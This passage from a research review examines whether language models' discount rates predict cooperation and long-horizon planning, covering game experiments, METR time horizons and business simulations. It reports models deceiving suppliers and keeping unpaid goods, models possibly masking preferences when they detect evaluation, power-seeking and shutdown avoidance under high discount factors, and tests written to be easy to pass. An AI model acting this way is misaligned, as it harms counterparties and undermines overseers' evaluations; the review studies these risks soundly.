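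Even in round 200, a player can expect an average of three more rounds. Defecting against a grim-trigger partner gains 2 points immediately but loses 3 in each later round, for an expected loss of 9 points, so cooperation is worthwhile throughout the game.

The prompt described a cooperative strategy in which a player who is exploited defects for three rounds and then forgives. It also told each copy to expect the other to follow this strategy. Kang compared three procedures:

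- In the plain version, the model chose a move directly, with its usual step-by-step reasoning switched off.
- In the predict-then-act version, the model first predicted the other player's next move and then chose its own.
- In the planning version, the model inferred which strategy the other player was following, and the procedure simulated how different strategies would do against it over the coming rounds.

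Kang checked rounds 190 to 200 in 20 games per procedure. The pairs followed the cooperative path 99.5 per cent of the time with planning and never with predict-then-act or the plain version. When the players had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, they followed it 73 per cent of the time with planning, 15 per cent with predict-then-act and never with the plain version.

The planning and plain versions had the same model, payoffs and stated probability, but an observer who inferred discount factors from their choices would conclude that the planning version was patient and the plain version very impatient. The plain version's apparent impatience is as-if discounting, because it had no way to work out the later effects of its move. The planning procedure also supplied part of the answer from outside the model by running the simulations, so its success shows more about what the combined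 system can do than about what the model does unaided.

### Faults that can look like patience or impatience

A test can detect a response to the future only if it includes values on both sides of the relevant threshold. For the four experiments with a prisoner's dilemma, the thresholds are:

| Experiment | Grim trigger | Risk dominance | Continuation probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.9 |
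| Zheng and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0, 0.5, 0.75 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Kang | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75, after 200 certain rounds |

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected the first release of their study of seven models. Every prisoner's dilemma in the study lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. The first release compared the models with players who know which round is last and should therefore defect throughout. By that standard, a model that cooperated 90 per cent of the time looked irrational. But a player who hasn't been told when the game will end may reasonably expect it to continue, which can make cooperation worthwhile. The cooperation rate therefore doesn't measure a model's discount factor or its ability to reason backwards from the end.

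**Empty replies.** The same study limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Some models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned an empty reply, which the software recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. In the recorded data, overall cooperation fell to 76 per cent, which could be mistaken for impatience or for defection near the end of a game. Among valid replies, it stayed between 89 and 95 per cent to the last round. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the error by checking each recorded move against the model's original reply.

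The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 appear throughout the literature on the prisoner's dilemma, so a model may have learned from it that cooperating and retaliating does well with them. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this familiarity helps explain why models did best in this dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that remembering the literature is of limited use when opponents are unfamiliar and the ending is uncertain. But their models often drew on the literature to identify an opponent as a known strategy such as tit-for-tat.

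Changing one payoff would help show whether a model is calculating or repeating a familiar lesson. If P, the payoff for mutual defection, rises from 1 to 2.5, the continuation probability above which cooperation is the better choice against a grim-trigger partner rises from 0.5 to 0.8. At a continuation probability of 0.75, a model that calculates should then switch from cooperating to defecting against that partner, while a model that is repeating the lesson would probably keep cooperating.

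Some models cooperate by default, even when they cannot gain by it, as GPT-4o mini did in the shortest tournament games and, less often, in the donation game without messages. A high cooperation rate in a long game is therefore weak evidence that a model values the future. Researchers need to subtract from that rate the model's cooperation rate in a single-round game described in the same words.

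*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports the same tendency in small open models. People in an earlier experiment cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 per cent when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds in both conditions, and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners. Gao and Raffo disguised the game by calling the moves "blue" and "yellow", but their example prompt lists the cooperative move first. Qwen's constant cooperation could therefore just as easily reflect a preference for the first option as for cooperation.

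A model's choices can depend on how a game is described. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described a bluffing game in three ways that were meant to be equivalent. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59 per cent of the time with each description, but GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 8 per cent with the original description to 67 and 65 per cent with the other two. Only the original used the word "bluff", but the descriptions also differed in how they displayed the legal moves, so the cause is unclear. Models may be just as sensitive to how a prompt describes a continuation probability, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the one-round game.

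At a continuation probability of 0.25, a match lasts 1.3 rounds on average, so most moves are opening moves. The overall cooperation rate mainly measures how often a model cooperates on its first move, whereas in longer matches it also depends on how the partner behaves. Comparing only opening moves removes this difference.

Inexperience may also hide a model's tendency to cooperate more when the future matters more, as it did in people's first games. The models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments could see only the current match, so each match was in effect their first. It would be fairer to give the models a record of earlier games or compare them with people new to the game.

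### Measuring both in the same model

None of these experiments compares a model's cooperation with a discount rate measured from the same model's choices. Correlating the two across models would be a weak test, because with eight models the correlation would have to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A better design would measure one model's discount factor and use it to predict the game in which that model stops cooperating.

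Suppose a model's choices between sooner and later points show that it discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.7 a month. It then plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma for a user who receives the points at the end of each round, with rounds a month apart. The researcher tells the model in the prompt that the game has no end and that its partner is a program following grim trigger, but doesn't give it a discount factor. The payoffs are T = 50, R = 30 and S = 0, and the researcher varies P. The minimum discount factor for cooperation is 20/(50 − P), so the model should cooperate when P is 20 (threshold 0.67) and defect when P is 23 (threshold 0.74). A model with a monthly factor of 0.9 should cooperate until P reaches about 28.

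The experiment would need three controls:

1. In a version that states a monthly discount factor of 0.7, the model should switch at the same value of P. If it doesn't, it can't do the calculation, and its behaviour without a stated factor says little about its patience.
2. In a single-round version, a self-interested model should defect. If it cooperates, niceness could explain its cooperation in the repeated game too.
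3. In versions with different wording, labels and order of options, the switching point should stay the same.

With an open model, the researcher could also steer its time preference internally, as Mráz and Shenk did for money choices. If steering raises the measured monthly discount factor from 0.7 to 0.9, the switching point should move from a P of about 21 to about 28. Mráz and Shenk's steering also changed how well the model planned, so the researcher should repeat the version with a stated factor of 0.7 while steering. If the model follows the stated factor, its switching point in that version should stay at about 21. A shift only in the version without a stated factor would be good evidence that the model's own discounting affects whether it cooperates.

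## Whether a discount rate can indicate long-horizon planning in AI systems

Even a discount factor that correctly predicts when a model stops cooperating may reveal little about how far ahead the model can plan. A company considering letting a language model manage a pension fund might ask whether the model gives weight to what the fund will be worth in 2050, can foresee how a purchase today will affect that value, and can stick to an investment plan through thousands of small decisions. The company might also worry that the model will pursue aims beyond managing the fund.

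A discount rate most directly measures how much weight a model gives to outcomes in 2050. It also provides some evidence about aims beyond the task, because a model that gave no weight to anything after its task ended would have no reason to work towards such aims. But money questionnaires concern sums paid to a user or an imaginary participant, and a model may weigh those quite differently from its own goals. A discount rate is at best indirect evidence of foresight and execution, since a patient agent can be very bad at forecasting.

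### A deadline that makes patience irrelevant

Rios-Sialer and colleagues separated patience from planning by adding a deadline to some of their choices between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Without a deadline, the choice depends on patience. An exponential discounter waits for $100,000 if her yearly discount factor is at least 0.84, and for $500,000 if it is at least 0.71. If the money has to arrive within two years, the ten-year payment is worth nothing to her, so even a perfectly patient agent should take the $20,000.

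The researchers gave each of 30 models 960 prompts, with deadlines from one month to 50 years or none at all. They also varied the size of the later payment, the order and labels of the options, and the scenario. They called a model coherent if it took the $20,000 when the deadline was one, two or five years away. These are the shares of answers that chose the ten-year payment:

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
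|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen3-4B looked more patient than people on Kirby's questionnaire, but its answers were coherent only 24 per cent of the time. It chose the late payment more often as the deadline was extended from one year to five, even though the payment would have arrived after the deadline in every case. The longer deadline may simply have made a long-term answer seem more fitting.

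The Instruct version usually chose whichever option came first, so its answers weren't random, even though they look it. With a two-year deadline, reversing the order of the options changed its answer every time. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude models, were coherent in 95 to 100 per cent of their answers.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models followed a crude rule of taking the early payment whenever the deadline was less than ten years away. The test can't confirm this because the later payment always came at ten years, so the rule and correct reasoning give the same answers. The researchers point out that the smaller Claude models chose based on the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years. But both payments arrive before those deadlines, so either choice meets them. A better test would move the later payment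 to four years and keep a five-year deadline. A model that compares the dates could then wait for the larger sum, while one that follows the rule would still take the $20,000.

An extremely impatient model would also pass the deadline test, because it would take the $20,000 regardless of the deadline. Researchers therefore need to compare each model's answers with and without the deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the late payment 94 per cent of the time without the deadline and never with it, so the deadline clearly affected its choice.

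A pass is weak evidence of foresight, because the model only has to compare dates given in the prompt. Failure is more informative, since a model that overlooks a stated deadline will probably also overlook delays it has to work out for itself.

### Tasks that would take a person a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures long-horizon ability more directly than a discount rate does. It times skilled people on software tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the curve predicts the agent will complete half the time.

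METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because none depends on another.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and finds that the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR released new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6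 months. A 40-hour week would be about 22 times o3's horizon.

The exact horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimates about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The same error would change the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30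 minutes to 5 hours.

Success on long tasks puts a loose limit on how impatient an agent can be. Suppose a program must take 1,000 actions, each requiring a little effort, before it receives its only reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, the reward would have a weight of 0.00004 at the start, and the program would probably not start the task. If a program finishes the task because it is working for the reward, it must discount much less than that. But it may instead have learned to take whatever step usually comes next, in which case no discount factor describes its behavior.

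Success on these tasks also doesn't show that a model has foresight in work whose results are slow to appear or hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

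Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data on research inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, he puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal work. The gap may be smaller, because Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a general index of model ability. Even so, the gap suggests that a horizon measured on tidy software tasks does not carry over to messier work.

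### A year in business

Simulated businesses come closer to the pension-fund case, because early decisions affect what the model can do months later. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

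GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. According to Andon Labs, the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at buying cheaply. The final balance therefore depends on both execution and bargaining skill, and a model could plan well and still end with less money than a better negotiator.

The simulation also contains a cleaner test of foresight, because only the money in the bank on the last day counts and unsold stock is worth nothing. A model that looks ahead should buy freely early in the year and run down its stock before the end. An evaluator could check when each model stops ordering, and whether it starts planning for the end of the year months or only days in advance.

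Good results in business don't imply cooperation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the three models did not collude with each other but all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol earned the most, $14,428, and kept goods it had not paid for.

Results from a simulation may not carry over to real markets. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems start real businesses from their own ideas. One of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

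### Choosing one step at a time

A model can fail at a long task even when it has all the information it needs and no reason to prefer early rewards. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that require linking several facts. For example, finding which team plays in the city where someone was born requires looking up the birthplace and then the team. The researchers gave the model a map of facts that always contained a path to the answer. They kept the model the same (by default, the small LLaMA 3.1 8B) and changed only how it chose its path.

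The plain version took whichever next step scored highest. A second version kept several promising paths open at once, a method called beam search. The third simulated what would follow each step before choosing. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of steps increased in the first two versions, and more slowly in the third.

The researchers also built traps, which were first steps that looked good but led away from the answer. The plain version and beam search often took them. All three versions did about equally well when the researchers forced the correct first step, and all three failed when the researchers forced the trap, so most of the errors came from choosing the wrong first step.

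Wang and colleagues prove that choosing each step by its immediate score can be arbitrarily bad. If the highest-scoring first step leads to nothing and another leads to a reward of M, a program that chooses this way gets 0, however large M is. Beam search has the same weakness, because enough high-scoring dead ends will push the right path off its list. In some of these problems, looking one step further is enough to find the best path.

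None of these programs discounts later rewards, but the plain version would look very impatient, as the plain version of Kang's model did. The results are less informative about current frontier models. The paper treats step-by-step reasoning as choosing whichever step looks best at the moment, but a model that writes out its reasoning at length can compare the consequences of several steps before taking one.

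### Why the weight on the future matters for safety

Safety researchers care about discounting partly because an agent that values the distant future has more reason to gain and keep power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues showed mathematically that in many environments, most possible goals make it best to keep options open, and that this tendency can depend on γ.

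A small example shows how. Suppose an agent can settle at once in one final state, or go to a junction and choose among three others a step later. Once it settles, it stays there forever. Each final state, and the junction itself, pays a reward per step that we draw at random between 0 and 1. If the single state pays a, the junction pays h and the best of the other three pays m, the junction is the better choice when

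(1 − γ)h + γm > a.

On average h is 1/2 and m is 3/4. Since a is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the junction is better is

(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

An agent can choose between a single state and a junction that leads to three others. With a discount factor of γ = 0, it goes to the junction for half of all possible goals. As γ approaches 1, the share rises to three quarters, or to nine tenths if the junction leads to nine states. If the single state means being switched off, a patient agent will prefer to avoid it for most goals.

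The result applies to agents that choose perfectly and have randomly drawn goals. Real systems make mistakes, and training gives them particular goals, if it gives them any. Even with a discount factor γ near 1, an agent that can't see past the junction would have no reason to prefer it.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues put more weight on planning ability. They worry about programs that learn from reward and plan over long periods better than people do. Such a program could secure its reward by preventing anyone from interfering with it. They argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, because testing them would be either dangerous or uninformative.

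*Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a post by a self-described non-expert, proposes building AI systems that ignore the distant future. An AI's utility would drop to zero after a set date, so it would gain nothing from schemes that take longer. Such a cut-off is safer than steep exponential discounting in one respect. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, a plan that takes 30 days and yields 100 times as much utility as honest work today is still worth 4.2 times as much, so the agent would pursue it. With a cut-off at 20 days, a reward on day 30 would be worth nothing to the agent, however large it was.

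How short the horizon must be to prevent great harm depends on what the system can do in that time. A very capable system might cause such harm within hours, but a horizon of seconds would leave most systems unable to do anything useful.

*MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tries to keep the benefits of foresight by leaving it to an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, each action is credited only with its immediate reward plus the overseer's judgement of how promising it looks.

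In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software. Ordinary training can teach a model to write tests that are easy to pass, because that raises its later reward. MONA removes this incentive by giving the test-writing step no credit when the software later passes. But it also removes the incentive to learn good long-term strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognise.

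### Long-term aims from short-term reward

Some researchers doubt that short-term training reliably produces a short-sighted system. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay that collects arguments for this view, describes an AI that receives a reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day. It is never rewarded for the next day's stamps, but it might come to care about them anyway, because "collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until midnight" and training may favour simple goals.

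An AI may also learn to plan beyond its last reward even when training works as intended. Suppose a programmer rewards an AI for each new software feature according to how many users she expects it to attract. To score well, the AI may learn to forecast future users itself and choose features on that basis, even though those users would arrive long after its last reward. MONA's overseer also judges actions by their future effects, so it could encourage the same kind of forecasting.

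Selection between training runs can have a similar effect. Suppose developers train 100 stamp collectors and, every 50 days, replace the worst half with copies of the best. A collector that gives up a few stamps today to get many more tomorrow will do well over the 50 days, although no daily reward favours doing so. *Non-myopia stories* cites experiments by David Krueger and colleagues in which adding an outer selection loop like this sometimes made programs act to benefit later episodes.

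The usual reply is that nothing in training should lead a system to optimize for outcomes that never affect its reward. In the comments, the essay's author added that no experiment seemed to have shown this happening without such an outer loop. A reader pointed out that Krueger's group had also described an ordinary Q-learning program that sometimes took far-sighted actions in a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. That result shows it can happen in a very small problem, but not how often it would happen in a large model.

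Another objection is that a system may behave far-sightedly without having a far-sighted goal. Training a system to collect stamps might instead produce habits that led to stamps in the past. Such a system could behave patiently in familiar situations without comparing distant outcomes. The counter-argument is that planning works better than habit when circumstances change, so training in varied conditions should favour systems that plan. Researchers could test whether a system plans by changing the consequences of a familiar action. A system that plans should adjust as soon as it learns of the change, while one that relies on habit would need new experience first.

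Whichever side is right, neither γ nor the length of a training episode can show how much a trained system values the future, because both describe what the designers rewarded. Researchers have to test the system to find out how it treats distant outcomes.

### Four tests of one model

Suppose a language model's answers to money questions suggest that it discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.95 a month. An evaluator wants to know whether this figure indicates how the model plans, and works out what it implies in four tests. A factor of 0.85 would give clearly different predictions:

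| Test | Monthly factor 0.95 | Monthly factor 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Value now of $100 in a month | $95 | $85 |
| $20,000 in 6 months or $40,000 in 12 months, with no deadline | Waits | Takes the $20,000 |
| Most it will pay for a machine that earns $100 a month for 24 months | $1,345 | $555 |
| Largest temptation, T, at which it cooperates in a monthly game with R = 3 and P = 1 | 41 | 14.3 |

An evaluator using a questionnaire repeats the money questions with different wording, languages and orders of options. If these changes move the estimate from 0.95 to 0.85, it is too unstable to use. She also includes pairs in which the later sum is no larger than the earlier one. In the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, answering as a heroin patient, once chose to wait 117 days for the same amount. A model that waits without gaining anything is acting out patience, so its low discount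 rate shouldn't count as evidence that it prefers larger rewards.

With a discount factor of 0.95, the original choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 in ten years can't be used for the deadline test, because the model would take the $20,000 even without a deadline. The evaluator therefore uses the $40,000 payment in the table, which the model should wait for. If she sets a deadline of nine months, the model should switch to the $20,000. If she then moves the $40,000 to month eight, it should switch back. If the model keeps choosing a payment it can't receive, then a high discount factor can coexist with very poor planning.

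In the next test, on costly investment, the model runs a simulated shop whose owner withdraws the profits every month. It can buy the machine for $1,000, which is worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.95 but not at 0.85. In one version the prompt states what the machine will earn, and in another the model has to work this out from sales records. In a control, the evaluator tells the model to maximise total profit over the 24 months, so it should be willing to pay up to $2,400.

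If the model refuses the machine at $1,000 even when the prompt states the earnings, its questionnaire answers don't carry over to this task. Buying at $2,000 without the control instruction would also suggest that they don't carry over, perhaps because the model assumes that the owner wants the largest total. If it buys only when the prompt states the earnings, the discount factor may measure its preferences accurately but is a poor measure of its foresight. A model that fails the control probably can't do the planning, so its other choices in the shop are weak evidence about its patience.

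The model plays the repeated monthly game proposed earlier, against grim trigger and with the same controls, but S is −60 and the evaluator varies T. The model should cooperate when T is 31, where the threshold discount factor is 0.93, and defect when T is 61, where the threshold is 0.97. If it passes the controls but switches at a very different T, the discount factor from its questionnaire doesn't determine whether it cooperates.

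In both the shop and the game, a simulated month may pass in seconds, and the model may not treat it as a delay at all. The model would then look more patient in those tests than on the questionnaire, even if it weighed real delays consistently. The evaluator can check for this by asking the model ordinary money questions about dates inside the simulation.

### What a useful indicator would have to do

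A discount rate must be reliable to be usable, and reliability is harder to judge for a model than for a person. If researchers remove the randomness from a model's answers, it will usually answer the same question the same way every time. The model then gets a nearly perfect retest score even if it always picks the second option, as Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to do. A fair retest would change the wording and order but keep the sums and dates the same. Researchers also need to repeat the retest for each new version of a model, since further training may change the answers.

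The rate should also correlate more strongly with other measures of patience, such as choices in the shop, than with measures of general ability. If researchers compared 20 models and found that those with lower discount rates had longer METR time horizons, the reason might be that newer models are better at both arithmetic and software. Comparing models of similar ability would help rule this out, as would steering a single model to be more or less patient. But steering may not isolate patience, since Mráz and Shenk found that it changed Qwen3-32B's travel planning as well as its advice about money.

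A discount rate would help evaluators predict behaviour if it improved their forecast of which models invest early in a year-long simulation, beyond what a general ability score predicts. Apart from Mráz and Shenk's work with travel itineraries, the studies of language models' patience did not check it against long tasks. People's discount rates are only weakly linked to their everyday behaviour, which is a reason not to assume that models' rates would predict how they behave on such tasks.

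A model may also change its answers if it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that frontier models could often tell records of tests from records of real use. Kirby's questionnaire is presumably especially easy to recognise. A model trying to appear sensible might choose the larger, delayed rewards, while one trying to appear harmless might choose the smaller, immediate ones to hide its interest in the distant future. The evaluator can't correct for this without knowing which impression the model is trying to give.

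An evaluator can make the test harder for the model to notice. She can place the choice of machine among hundreds of routine shop decisions, rather than asking about patience, and compare runs with and without signs of an evaluation. If the model buys the machine only when those signs are present, its choices in tests are a poor guide to its behaviour in use. If it buys the machine in both cases, either its preference is the same in both or it recognised the test both times. With an open model, researchers could look for activations that indicate awareness of a test, suppress them, and see whether the choice changes.
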